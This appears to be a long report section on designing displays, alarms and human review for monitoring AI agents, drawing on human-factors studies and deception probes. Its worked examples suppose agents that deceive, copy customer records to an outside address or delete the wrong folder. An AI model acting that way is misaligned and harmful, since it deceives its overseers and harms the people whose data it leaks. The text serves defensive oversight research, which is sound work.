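*Ecological Interface Design* (Vicente and Rasmussen, 1992) bases displays on the constraints that a working system obeys, which follow from physical laws, the system's construction and its purpose. A fault breaks at least one of these constraints. Since nobody knows in advance which one will break, the display should show every constraint that matters to the system's goals, including all the variables in it. Designers often instead list the faults they expect and display whatever an operator needs to diagnose each one, but this does not help with a fault that nobody expected.

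A water tank that receives 5 litres a second and releases 3 should gain 2 litres a second. If it gains only 1, a litre a second is unaccounted for, perhaps because of a crack, an open valve or a faulty meter. An operator who sees three separate numbers has to do this subtraction repeatedly. A display that draws the expected gain beside the measured one shows the discrepancy as a visible gap, even if the designer never anticipated a crack.

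Vicente and Rasmussen organise the constraints into levels. For a process plant, the levels from top to bottom are the plant's purpose, the flows of mass and energy, general functions such as cooling, the components, and their appearance and location. The operator can see at the top level which goal is in danger, then follow the links down to the parts that serve it.

One argument for showing constraints visually is that perception is fast and seldom badly wrong. In an early experiment by Egon Brunswik, people judged sizes either by eye or by arithmetic. Arithmetic gave exactly correct answers more often, but it also produced some extreme errors, and its answers varied more than ten times as much as judgments by eye.

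For software agents, some constraints can be checked by counting. Every action an agent requests should be completed, failed or still waiting. If an agent has requested 100 actions and only 95 fall into one of these categories, someone should find out what happened to the other five.

Industrial operators using displays redesigned to show the condition of the plant detected events before the first alarm 48 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for operators using traditional displays, according to Chemical Processing's *ASM Outperforms Traditional Interface*. The two groups' interfaces also differed in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of showing constraints.

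### What to combine and what to keep apart

In *The proximity compatibility principle*, Christopher Wickens and Melody Carswell advise designers to place information close together if people use it for the same task or mental operation. Closeness can mean a shared location, a shared colour or a single figure. Information that people have to judge separately should therefore stay separate.

A display can suit one task but not another. In an experiment that Bruce Coury and colleagues published in 1989, people identified the state of a system from four variables, shown as a polygon or as digits. *Time Stress and the Processing of Visual Displays* (Coury and Boulette, 1992) reports that people were faster with the polygon when the values pointed clearly to one state. They were slower with it when they had to ignore uninformative values, because they could not easily separate the shape into its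 individual variables. This uncertainty made little difference to the speed of people using digits.

An operator supervising agents has both kinds of task. They need to see an agent's error rate beside its action rate to work out what is wrong with that agent, and the error rates of all the agents side by side to work out whether a shared server is failing. One layout cannot group the rates both ways, so the operator may need a second, smaller view for comparing agents.

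### Normal ranges and small graphs

Shading the normal range behind a graph spares the operator from remembering it. Matthias Görges and colleagues used such shading in intensive care displays that combined 12-hour graphs, target zones and the state of the drug pumps. Sixteen nurses had to decide which of two patients needed attention first. They decided faster and more accurately with these displays than with conventional monitors, as did 15 doctors later. But nine of the nurses preferred the conventional monitors.

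A small addition to a familiar display can also help. In a study of 22 anaesthetists and trainees, a triangle appeared beside a number when software calculated that the value was probably changing, and the triangle grew as the probability rose. Andrade and colleagues report that the triangles reduced detection time by an average of 14.4 seconds and lowered the share of missed events from 18.8 to 11.2 per cent. The benefit depends on how well the software recognises a change.

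With many agents, the graphs have to be small. Small multiples are rows of little graphs with the same scales, so an odd one differs in shape from its neighbours. A horizon graph saves more space by folding the graph over itself. If a graph is 60 pixels tall with the normal value in the middle, flipping the lower half upwards and giving it another colour reduces the height to 30 pixels. Cutting the result into three bands and overlaying them, with darker shades for more extreme values, reduces it to 10. A stack of 120 such graphs is 1,200 pixels tall instead of 7,200.

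Compressing graphs can make changes slower to notice. In screen-based simulations, anaesthetists took longer to notice changes when graphs were less tall or when there were more variables. Horizon graphs partly compensate because a large deviation shows up as a dark patch, but to read an exact value, the viewer has to work out which band it belongs to. They therefore seem better suited to finding an agent that is behaving unusually than to diagnosing the problem.

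### A record for someone who looked away

People who look away from a screen can miss even large changes, and most displays show only the current state when they look back. Harvey Smallman and Mark St. John developed Change History Explicit (CHEX), a tool that lists each significant change in a table. Selecting an entry highlights the aircraft on a map, and the user can sort the table by time, aircraft or type of change.

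In *Improving Recovery from Multi-task Interruptions Using an Intelligent Change Awareness Tool*, Smallman and St. John describe two experiments in which students watched a simulated airspace for threatening changes. In the first, the airspace held 13 or 40 aircraft, and people sometimes had to leave the display for a minute of mental arithmetic. Those with an ordinary map correctly identified only 34 per cent of critical changes. A plain list of changes helped, but adding red circles around the changed aircraft did not help further, perhaps because the circles cluttered the map and all looked alike. With 40 aircraft, people identified changes 80 per cent faster with CHEX, the change awareness tool, than with the ordinary map, and 40 per cent faster than with the circles.

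The second experiment tested a replay of the missed period at 20 times normal speed.

| Display after an interruption | Changes detected |
|---|---|
| Ordinary map | 60% |
| Replay | 60% |
| Replay with changes marked | nearly 80% |
| CHEX | 100% |

The replay failed because people had to notice the changes in it unaided, as they would have on the live map. An operator returning to a screen of agents would probably do better with a list of what had changed than with a fast-forwarded video.

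The 100 per cent figure is a best case, because the experiments did not test how software would decide which changes are significant. A list also takes attention away from the live display. In a later air-warfare simulation, where detecting changes was only one part of defending a ship, CHEX made people more likely to miss them.

### Boxes and shading

Software can also mark the places where it suspects a fault. Radiology software has traditionally drawn a box or circle around each suspicious spot. This is called hard highlighting because a place is either marked or not. *Improving Human-Machine Cooperative Visual Search With Soft Highlighting* (Kneusel and Mozer, 2016) compared it with soft highlighting, which makes a place more conspicuous as the software's confidence rises.

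Researchers trained a neural network to find one chain's restaurants in grey satellite photographs. The soft display shaded patches red, with more saturated colour where the network was more confident. The hard display drew a red box wherever confidence exceeded 0.5. When every photograph contained a restaurant and people kept clicking until they found it, they took 5.2 seconds with shading and 7.4 with boxes. In two further experiments, each with 90 people, a third of the photographs had no restaurant.

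| Result | No marks | Boxes | Shading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants found, with repeated attempts | 43.9% | 62.8% | 70.7% |
| Time to decide there was none, with repeated attempts | 9.4 s | 9.6 s | 11.3 s |
| Restaurants found, with one answer | 18% | 29% | 34% |
| d′, with one answer | 1.90 | 2.49 | 2.70 |

The network alone had a d′ of about 2 to 2.2, so people and the network together did better than either alone. But both kinds of marking also increased false alarms, and the difference in d′ between shading and boxes was only marginally reliable when calculated for each person.

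Marking part of an image can make people neglect the rest. Kneusel and Mozer review a mammography study in which marking the wrong place led to twice as many missed targets as marking nothing. In another experiment, people looked for a T among Ls in visual noise. Marks improved their sensitivity at the marked places and reduced it elsewhere, and eye tracking showed that people searched a smaller area.

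Marking faults on a display can raise the overall detection rate even though operators miss more of the unmarked faults. Suppose an operator finds half of all faults unaided. Software then marks 80 per cent of them, and the operator finds 80 per cent of the marked faults but only 20 per cent of the others. The overall rate rises to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 per cent, while the rate for unmarked faults falls from 50 to 20 per cent. The unmarked faults are likely to include the kinds that nobody trained the software to recognise.

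Kneusel and Mozer did not find this drawback in their own test. When the network's confidence in a restaurant was below 0.5, people did about as well with boxes as with no marks, and better with shading. Faint shading may have drawn some of them to a restaurant that would not have had a box.

With soft highlighting, most of each satellite photograph stayed grey, so a red patch had a plain background. The earlier warning about giving each token its own shade therefore doesn't rule out soft highlighting. Grading the colour of agents' tiles should work in the same way if the tiles of healthy agents stay close to grey.

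### Listening instead of watching

Sonification turns data into continuous sound, which people can hear wherever they are looking. Operating theatres already use it. A monitor beeps with each heartbeat, and the pitch drops as the patient's blood oxygen falls. An anaesthetist can hear the decline while looking at the patient, before it triggers an alarm.

*Sonification of network traffic flow for monitoring and situational awareness* (Debashi and Vickers, 2018) describes SoNSTAR, a system that turns a computer network's traffic into sound because administrators have other work to do and cannot keep watching a screen. In a user study, SoNSTAR improved situational awareness, meaning people's grasp of what was happening. The study does not show how many seconds sound would save an operator in detecting a faulty agent. Giving each of 40 agents a distinct sound would be hard on the listener, so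 sound seems more useful for conveying the state of the whole group.

### A panel for 40 agents

These methods can be combined in one panel. Suppose 40 agents do similar work. Each has a fixed tile with three bars side by side, for its actions per minute, the share of its actions that fail, and its score on a deception probe. The first two are averages over five minutes and the third over one minute. Each bar's height depends on

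*z* = (current value − normal average) / normal standard deviation,

so that all three tops sit at the same level when an agent is working normally. A grey band marks the range from −3 to +3. Any part of a bar above the band turns red, and becomes more vivid the further it extends.

| | Normal average | Standard deviation | Agent stuck in a loop | Agent leaking data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions per minute | 12 | 1 | 30 | 12 |
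| Share of actions that fail | 5% | 2.8 points | 60% | 5% |
| Probe score | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

On a healthy panel, the operator sees 40 nearly level rows of grey bars, 120 bars in all. If healthy values follow a bell curve, a band from −2 to +2 would leave five or six healthy bars outside it on average. With the wider band, from −3 to +3, the operator would still see at least one healthy bar outside it in about 28 per cent of glances, if the bars vary independently.

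Suppose one agent keeps retrying a command that fails. Its error bar leaves the band after about 20 seconds and its action bar after about 50, while its probe bar stays level. The operator sees two red bars on the left of the tile, which suggests that the agent is working fast but failing. Another agent copies customer records to an outside address. It works at its usual pace and every action succeeds, so the first two bars stay level. If the probe responds to what the agent is doing, the third bar leaves the band after about 30 seconds, and the operator sees a single red bar on the right.

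A list beside the tiles records each crossing for an operator who was looking elsewhere. The panel could also click softly for every failed action. Forty healthy agents would produce about 24 clicks a minute, and the looping agent would raise this to about 41. The operator could hear that something had changed, but not which agent had caused it. The clicks would not reveal the data leak, which adds no failed actions.

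Neither the bars nor the clicks would reveal an agent that deletes the wrong folder through a misunderstanding, because its pace and error rate would be normal. To catch this, the panel needs another constraint, such as a rule that an agent should change nothing outside its assigned folder. The count of changes outside the folder should always be zero, so a single one would be visible at once. This constraint would still miss the mistake if the wrong files were inside the assigned folder.

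The probe bar is the weakest part of the design. A tank's contents obey a law of physics and requested actions have to add up, but researchers have established few comparable relations among a language model's activations. A designer therefore has no fixed shape to draw for a healthy model's internal state. The designer could instead record how several probe scores normally vary together and display departures from that pattern. But the pattern might change with a new task or model version, and the display would then show healthy work as a fault. It would also fail to reveal any fault that left the pattern intact.

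## Alarms and automated monitors that call a person

An operator with a well-designed panel still has to keep looking at it. In many factories, cockpits and power stations, software monitors for faults instead and calls a person to judge the cases it flags. This avoids much of the difficulty of searching a display and keeping watch for long periods, but it works well only if enough of the alarms are real.

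### Why most alarms are false

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, set their probe's threshold so that it flagged 1 per cent of ordinary chat responses. At that threshold it caught 95 to 99 per cent of the deceptive responses in their tests. Suppose a company runs a probe like this on a million responses during an eight-hour shift, that one response in 1,000 is deceptive, and that the probe catches 95 per cent of those.

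| | Deceptive responses | Honest responses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 950 | 9,990 | 10,940 |
| No alarm | 50 | 989,010 | 989,060 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

An alarm sounds every 2.6 seconds, and only 950 of the 10,940 alarms, or 8.7 per cent, are real. The probe rarely flags an honest response, but there are so many honest responses that false alarms outnumber real ones by more than ten to one.

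The share of alarms that are real is called the positive predictive value. It follows from a rule about odds:

odds that an alarm is real = odds before the alarm × (hit rate / false-alarm rate).

Before the alarm, the odds of deception are 1 to 999. An alarm from the probe multiplies them by 0.95/0.01 = 95, making them 95 to 999, or about one real alarm for every 10.5 false ones. If only one response in 100,000 were deceptive, alarms would sound almost as often, but only about one in 1,050 would be real.

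A stricter threshold produces fewer alarms but more misses. The table assumes that the probe's scores form two bell curves of equal width, which gives a d′ of 3.97.

| False-alarm rate | Deceptive responses caught | Alarms per shift | Share of alarms that are real | Average time between alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 950 | 10,940 | 8.7% | 2.6 seconds |
| 0.1% | 811 | 1,810 | 45% | 16 seconds |
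| 0.01% | 600 | 700 | 86% | 41 seconds |

The last row is the least certain because real scores may not follow a bell curve so far from the average, and a developer would need to test 10,000 honest responses to expect one false alarm.

A second filter can remove false alarms without a stricter threshold. Suppose another AI model reads each flagged response and passes on 90 per cent of the deceptive ones and 5 per cent of the honest ones. The operator then gets about 1,350 alarms, one every 21 seconds, and 63 per cent of them are real. This assumes the two filters make independent mistakes. If both tended to mistake fiction for deception, for example, the second might pass on half the false alarms. The operator would then get 5,850 alarms, of which 15 per cent would be real.

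Even a perfect monitor would raise 1,000 alarms in this shift, one every 29 seconds, so the company would need more operators or a way of handling some alarms without an operator. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues call present probes promising but not yet good enough for a robust defence. With the 18.9 per cent hit rate that the *AgentDecept* probe has at its stricter threshold, fewer than 2 per cent of the alarms in the example would be real.

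### Setting the alarm for the pair

Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, showed that the best threshold for an alarm depends on how the person who checks its decisions copes with the workload. They modelled the alarm and the person as two detectors watching noisy evidence that partly overlaps. The alarm decides first, and the person then examines the evidence and confirms or rejects its decision, so the alarm's threshold determines how much work reaches the person. Designers usually choose the threshold that gives the alarm itself the best balance of hits and false alarms, which is not the best setting for the alarm and the person together.

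The probe example can illustrate the point. Suppose first that no person is involved, so that the software simply withholds every response it flags, and that a miss does 100 times as much harm as a false alarm. The best β is then 999/100, or about 10. For bell curves of equal width, the matching threshold is

*k* = d′/2 + ln(β)/d′ ≈ 1.99 + 0.58 = 2.57

standard deviations above the average honest response. There the probe catches 920 deceptive responses and raises about 6,070 alarms.

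Now suppose that an operator takes 30 seconds to judge each alarm and recognises 90 per cent of the real ones. The operator can examine 960 alarms in a shift. If these are chosen in no particular order, about 146 will be deceptive responses, and the operator will catch about 130 of them. A stricter threshold, with a false-alarm rate of 0.026 per cent, would produce about 950 alarms, 692 of them real. The probe would flag fewer deceptive responses than before, but the operator would have time to examine every alarm and would catch about 620. Examining the highest-scoring alarms first would have much the same effect.

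The best threshold is lower when an operator has fewer responses to supervise. An operator responsible for only 10,000 responses would get about 60 alarms at the looser threshold, which would take half an hour to check, and would have time to examine many more. But if the company lowered the threshold until 960 alarms filled the operator's shift, only about 1 per cent would be real, and the operator might stop taking them seriously.

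The person also needs evidence that the alarm lacks. In *The effects of correlation and response bias in alerted monitor displays*, people watched for abnormal states with the help of an automated alarm while doing a tracking task. The more the person's information overlapped with the alarm's, the worse the two together were at telling abnormal states from normal ones, and the alarm's benefits did not always outweigh its drawbacks. Each alarm should therefore show the agent's recent actions as well as the probe's score.

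### How people respond to unreliable alarms

Meyer distinguishes two ways people depend on an alarm in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*. Compliance means doing what the alarm calls for, and reliance means leaving the system alone until it sounds. An earlier experiment, *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), pointed to this distinction and found that people used the information from a warning system less well than they could have, whether or not it was valid.

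In Meyer's account, false alarms mainly reduce compliance and misses mainly reduce reliance. Some later experiments support this, while others found that false alarms reduce both. In the probe example, an operator has good reason to rely on the monitor's silence, because 99.995 per cent of unflagged responses are honest, but much less reason to comply with its alarms, because more than nine in ten are false.

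Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, measured how far compliance with alarms falls when fewer of them are real. In their first experiment, 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant. They did arithmetic to order supplies while an alarm system checked containers of the finished product. When a red light came on, they had five seconds to send the container back or let it pass, and they could not check whether the alarm was right. Depending on the group, 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of the alarms were real. The students had practised with feedback and had been told how reliable the system was.

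People tend to ignore alarms when many of them are false, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. In one experiment, when 10 per cent of the alarms were real, people responded to only about 16 per cent of them in the second half of the session. When 70 or 90 per cent were real, they responded to almost all. In the three groups where at most half of the alarms were real, 16 of the 35 people ignored more than 90 per cent of the alarms.

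Ignoring the alarms was reasonable under the rules of the experiment. A correct decision earned two points and a wrong one lost two, so when fewer than half of the alarms were real, people who could not tell real alarms from false ones did best by ignoring them all. Another 16 people responded to only some alarms, which is a worse strategy. If 30 per cent of alarms are real, someone who ignores them all is right 70 per cent of the time, while someone who responds to a random 30 per cent is right only 58 per cent.

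An operator supervising AI should weigh the errors differently, because a miss may do far more harm than a false alarm. If 8.7 per cent of alarms are real and the operator cannot check them, responding is worthwhile when a miss does more than 10.5 times as much harm as a false alarm. But every interruption disrupts the operator's work, and they may never learn of a miss, so in practice they may respond as the students did.

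In their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues gave people access to data that showed whether an alarm was right, and the cry-wolf effect shrank dramatically. This remained true when checking took more effort, although adding another task affected how people responded. An operator should therefore be able to open the relevant part of an agent's record directly from the alarm. However, an operator who gets an alarm every 2.6 seconds does not have time to check each one.

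False alarms can be worth having if they prevent misses. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, Wickens and Colcombe had student pilots keep a cursor on target while an alert warned them of aircraft on a collision course. The alert made equal numbers of misses and false alarms for one group of 12, while a lower threshold for another 12 produced four false alarms for each miss. The second group was much better at detecting conflicts, with a d′ of 3.38 compared with 1.89, and also better at tracking. The alert's own sensitivity was nearly the same for both groups, and Wickens and Colcombe could not fully explain such a large gain.

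About 70 per cent of the alerts at the lower threshold were still real, because half of the aircraft were on a collision course. Wickens and Colcombe warn that the benefit may not extend to rare events, where most alerts would be false. They also compared spoken alerts with a coloured border around the traffic display. In the first group, d′ was 2.14 with speech and 1.37 with the border, which suggests that an important alarm should make a sound even if the screen also shows it. In the second group, where alerts were more frequent, speech had a much smaller advantage and showed signs of disrupting the tracking.

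### Alarms that show how likely they are

An ordinary alarm gives the same signal for a borderline case and a near-certain one. A likelihood alarm has two or more thresholds, so it can show, for example, an amber warning for a possible fault and a red one for a probable fault. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz introduced such displays in 1988 and found that they could help people divide their attention between tasks, although only four people took part.

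Wiczorek and Manzey, in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, tested the idea on 60 people in a similar simulated plant, using two systems that flagged the same number of containers. One showed a red alarm for every flagged container. The other split every 68 alerts into 52 amber warnings and 16 red alarms, and 14 of those red alarms were real.

| | Ordinary alarm | Amber warning | Red alarm |
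|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired the container, when checking was impossible | 67–70% | 31% | 99% |
| Checked first, when checking was possible | 92% | 92% | 37% |
| Repaired without checking, when checking was possible | 1% | 1% | 63% |

When people could not check, those with the likelihood alarm made fewer wrong decisions. When they could check, the two groups were about equally accurate. In both conditions, people with the likelihood alarm completed more of their other task, because they spent less time on alerts.

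Wickens and Colcombe found no such benefit when they gave their pilots a third level of alert. In the first group, tracking was slightly worse with three levels than with two. The third level did not make the pilots more accurate, which fits Wiczorek and Manzey's result for people who could check, because the pilots could see the traffic throughout. The effect on the second task is still disputed.

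A likelihood alarm would make the probe's output easier to handle, because the operator could deal with red alarms first and check amber warnings as time allowed. If the red threshold had a false-alarm rate of 0.01 per cent and the amber threshold 0.1 per cent, the operator would get 700 red alarms, 86 per cent of them real, and 1,110 amber warnings, 19 per cent of them real.

### How many alarms a person can handle

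The process industries have limits on how many alarms an operator should receive. EEMUA 191, a guide from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, rates an average of one alarm every ten minutes in normal running as very likely to be acceptable, one every five minutes as manageable, and more than one a minute as very likely to be unacceptable. ISA-18.2, a standard from the International Society of Automation, similarly rates about 150 alarms a day as acceptable and 300 as the most that one operator can manage. It classes more than ten alarms in ten minutes as a flood.

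At one alarm every ten minutes, an operator gets 48 in an eight-hour shift. Handling the 10,940 alarms from the probe would take 228 operators, and handling the 1,000 from a perfect monitor would take 21. These limits assume that the operator must diagnose a fault in a plant and act on it. An operator who only has to read a short extract could handle more alarms.

Even when the average alarm rate is acceptable, operators can face far more alarms in an emergency, because one fault can set off many. On 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disturbed the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. A valve was shut although the control system showed it as open, and liquid built up in a vessel behind it. About five hours later, about 20 tonnes of flammable hydrocarbons escaped and exploded. In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, the two operators faced 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds, which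 is close to the rate in the probe example.

The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's safety regulator, concluded in *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* that the number of alarms had made the operators' response less effective. It also criticised attempts to keep the unit running when the operators should have shut it down, and control-room graphics that gave no overview of the process. Without an overview, the operators had no easy way to see what the many alarms had in common.

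A group of AI agents could produce a similar flood. If a shared server failed and 200 agents each raised an alarm, the operator might overlook an unrelated alarm about a data leak. Software could combine the 200 into one alarm that names the server and lists the agents. But it should not hide the individual alarms, because some agents that seem to have the same problem may have a different one.

### Evidence from security analysts

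Security analysts already rely on automated monitors. Software monitors an organisation's network and turns suspicious patterns into alerts, which the analysts investigate one by one. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) cites a 2023 survey by the security company Vectra AI in which teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day. The teams could not deal with 67 per cent of them and reported that 83 per cent were false.

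If those figures are right and teams neglect alerts at random, a team would leave about 510 real alerts a day unexamined. The neglect is probably not random, since analysts learn which kinds of alert usually have a harmless cause. The figures also come from a company that sells security software and from the teams' own estimates, so they are better evidence that analysts feel overloaded than of how many attacks they miss. Hospitals have a similar problem. Conklin and colleagues cite estimates that 85 to 99.4 per cent of clinical alarms are invalid, and that intensive-care nurses may face 350 alarms per bed per day.

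Alerts that nobody can act on make this worse. Conklin and colleagues describe a submarine technician whose screen lists a serious intrusion beside an outdated printer and low disk space. The crew cannot fix some of the problems at sea, and some alerts never clear because they come from the way the system was installed. The technician learns to ignore the whole list.

Conklin and colleagues propose raising the threshold for minor alerts when a submarine's crew is busy and lowering it when the submarine is more exposed to attack. The software would estimate the crew's workload from the state of the vessel, such as its depth and the number of ships nearby, so nobody would have to wear sensors. The proposal follows from Sorkin and Woods's advice to set the alarm according to the operator's workload. It is still untested, and a wrong estimate could hide an alert from an operator who had time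 to deal with it.

### Could a weaker AI model judge the alarms instead?

Nardo concedes that a trusted, weaker model could probably make any judgement that takes a person minutes, which is a serious objection to fast human oversight. "Trusted" means that developers are confident the model is not working against them. In 30 seconds a person can read about 120 words, whereas a model can read an agent's whole record. The model does not get bored, and a company can run a copy for every alarm. If such a model can judge an alarm as well as a person can, the operator has little left to do.

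One reply is that AI models may share each other's mistakes, while a person makes different ones. Suppose two judges have sensitivities of *d*₁ and *d*₂, and the correlation between their errors is *r*. If software combines their evidence in the best possible way, the sensitivity of the pair is

d′ = √[(*d*₁² + *d*₂² − 2*r* *d*₁*d*₂) / (1 − *r*²)].

The table shows what different judges would add to a probe with a d′ of 2.5. The hurried person's sensitivity is what radiologists achieved after viewing a mammogram for a quarter of a second. The other sensitivities are assumptions.

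| Judge added to the probe | Judge's own d′ | Correlation with the probe's errors | Combined d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried person | 0.7 | 0 | 2.6 |
| Person with time to read | 1.5 | 0 | 2.9 |
| Weaker AI model | 2.0 | 0 | 3.2 |
| Weaker AI model | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.6 |
| Weaker AI model | 2.0 | 0.8 | 2.5 |

A model whose errors correlate strongly with the probe's adds nothing, however thoroughly it reads, but a person who only glances at the alarm adds very little, even if their errors are completely independent. The reply therefore holds only if the person has enough time and sees different evidence. Conklin and colleagues cite research in which people and machines benefited most from working together when tasks were complex and uncertain and their errors differed. This supports the reply in principle, but it does not show that people's errors differ enough from models' when people must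 judge within seconds. Developers could test this by giving people and models the same set of alarms and comparing their mistakes.

Another reply is that a person is worth including when decisions are rare and the stakes are high. The low-prevalence effect may not undermine this reply, because the operator in a two-stage arrangement sees only flagged cases. In the example, two independent filters raise the share of deceptive responses from 0.1 per cent of all responses to 63 per cent of flagged ones, so the operator would expect to find deception. If only one response in 100,000 were deceptive, the same filters would raise the share to 1.7 per cent, and the operator would again be looking for something rare. The reply is therefore weak for the rarest failures, which may also be the most serious.

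The last reply is that someone must be accountable for a serious decision, and a model cannot be. Detection rates cannot settle this claim about responsibility, but they do affect what it requires. An operator who has 2.6 seconds for each alarm is accountable in name only. Conklin and colleagues warn that overloaded operators tend either to ignore the display or to approve whatever the software recommends. A company could instead make a person accountable for work that doesn't have to happen within seconds: choosing the thresholds, deciding what the software may stop by itself, and checking samples of its decisions.

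Sampling can work at that slower pace. In the example with two independent filters, the second filter dismisses about 9,590 alarms per shift, of which 95 are real. A person who carefully checks 48 of the dismissed alarms each shift has a 38 per cent chance of finding at least one real alarm in one shift and a 99 per cent chance over ten.

People and models can also share the work. Conklin and colleagues mention a long-term study of analysts in a working security centre who used language models to gather context and interpret alerts, but not to make final decisions. The study recommended that the models present evidence instead of recommendations. It shows how the analysts preferred to work, but not whether the models would have made better decisions.

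### Which actions should call a person

*Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, a Partnership on AI paper co-written by staff of OpenAI, Microsoft and GitHub, recommends that automated monitors follow an agent's behaviour as it happens. When a monitor finds an anomaly, it should either stop the agent or call a person. This is advice to the industry and doesn't describe what those companies do.

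One paper recommends closer monitoring when an agent's actions have high stakes or can't be undone, and when the agent has more freedom, for example to choose its own tools or remember earlier sessions. Irreversible actions include transferring money, deleting records and sending messages. An agent that writes a draft in an isolated test environment needs less supervision. Because no single check catches every failure, the paper recommends checks before each action, during it and across the whole series of actions. It acknowledges that monitoring may cost about as much as running the agents, and that badly calibrated monitors could overwhelm operators or miss critical failures.

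A rule based on the type of action avoids one difficulty with probes, because the software only has to recognise that an agent is about to transfer money, for example, not that it is being deceptive. Suppose 200 agents each take 12 actions a minute, and one action in 10,000 is both irreversible and high-stakes. If the software holds each of these until a person approves it, the operator gets about 115 requests in an eight-hour shift, or one every four minutes, which is close to the industrial limits. But if only one in 1,000 of the held actions is wrong, the operator will see a wrong one about once every nine shifts, and the low-prevalence effect becomes a problem again.

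## From noticing a fault to stopping it

An operator who has to approve a bank transfer before it goes ahead can take a minute to think. The operator has less time when a running agent is deleting the wrong folder, because the agent keeps deleting files while the operator notices the fault, understands it, chooses a response and carries it out.

### Reaction times in the laboratory and on the road

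The fastest response is a simple reaction, in which one expected signal calls for one known action. People press a key about a quarter of a second after a light comes on. They take longer when there are several possible signals, each with its own key. In 1952 the psychologist William Edmund Hick tested people with up to ten lamps and found that reaction time rose with the logarithm of the number of lamps. Psychologists usually write Hick's law as

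RT = *a* + *b* log₂(*n* + 1),

where *n* is the number of equally likely signals, *a* covers seeing the signal and moving the finger, and *b* is the extra time per bit of uncertainty. The added 1 allows for the possibility that no signal comes. If *a* is 0.1 seconds and *b* is 0.15, one signal takes 0.25 seconds, three take 0.4 and 200 take about 1.25.

By this formula, even choosing among 200 stop buttons would add only a second. But Hick's law applies to people who already know which response goes with which signal. An operator who sees a tile turn red often doesn't know whether to stop the agent or let it continue.

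Research on automated driving is closer to the operator's job. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of how long drivers took to brake, steer or press a button after a warning or a critical event. The average was 2.72 seconds. Drivers who were supposed to be monitoring the road throughout averaged 2.14 seconds.

The averages for individual conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The slowest drivers had a 60-second countdown and no reason to hurry, so their times are a poor measure of how fast they could have responded. The table gives differences between conditions within the same studies.

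| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a phone or other device | +1.33 seconds |
| Having more time available | +1.35 seconds |
| Driving among other traffic | +0.49 seconds |
| Taking over for the second time | −1.00 second |
| Getting a sound or vibration instead of a purely visual warning | −1.41 seconds |

The last result comes from only a few studies, but it is another reason to give urgent alarms a sound. The benefit of a second attempt suggests that operators should practise stopping agents before they have to do it in a real incident.

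### Acting before understanding

A driver can turn the wheel without knowing what the surrounding cars are doing. In 2017 Zhenji Lu, Xander Coster and Joost de Winter showed people short videos of traffic and asked them to reconstruct the final scene. Viewers placed the cars more accurately the longer they watched, up to about 7 to 12 seconds, and their judgements of the cars' relative speeds were still improving at 20 seconds. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) cites an experiment in which drivers who had seven seconds to take over, a common allowance in such studies, had a poor grasp of the situation.

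People who have been supervising automation may also be less ready to respond to a fault than people who have been doing the task themselves. Psychologists call this the out-of-the-loop performance problem. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested it in 1995 by having people choose routes for a car with different amounts of help from an expert system. When the system failed, people who had relied on full automation took longer to decide than those who had worked by hand. They had taken in the basic information about as well, but understood less of what it meant. The problem was smaller when people had kept part of the decision for themselves. Endsley and Kiris thought the likely cause was the shift from actively working on a problem to passively watching.

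An operator could be out of the loop in the same way after an hour of watching tiles. They might know that agent 84's tile has been grey all morning but not what the agent is trying to do. Reading 200 words of its log at 238 words a minute takes 50 seconds, far longer than pressing a button.

### A supervisor who was not looking

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An experimental automated system was driving, and an operator sat behind the wheel to supervise it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, used the car's data and cameras to reconstruct the last six seconds before the crash (*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, 2019).

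| Seconds before impact | Automated system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected the pedestrian | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian but classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Identifies an imminent collision and holds back braking for one second | Still looking down |
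| About 1 | Still holding back | Looks up at the road |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Begins to steer |

The operator's phone was streaming a video, and she had been looking down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to begin responding and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. Drivers who are monitoring the road need an average of 2.14 seconds to take over, so even an attentive operator would have had little time to spare.

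Uber relied on the operator as the main safeguard in an emergency, but the alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, less time than a simple reaction takes. About 19 minutes earlier, she had taken control three seconds after another alert warned her that the automated system was disengaging. Full braking within 3.5 seconds of the first detection would have stopped the car in time, so an alert at first detection might have saved the pedestrian if the operator had responded as quickly as before and braked hard.

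But sounding an alert for every object the system could not classify might have produced many false alarms. Uber delayed emergency braking by a second for a similar reason. It had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking to avoid radar interference, and five months before the crash it had stopped putting a second operator in each car. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and the company's failure to guard against complacency as a contributing cause.

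### Pilots facing several alerts at once

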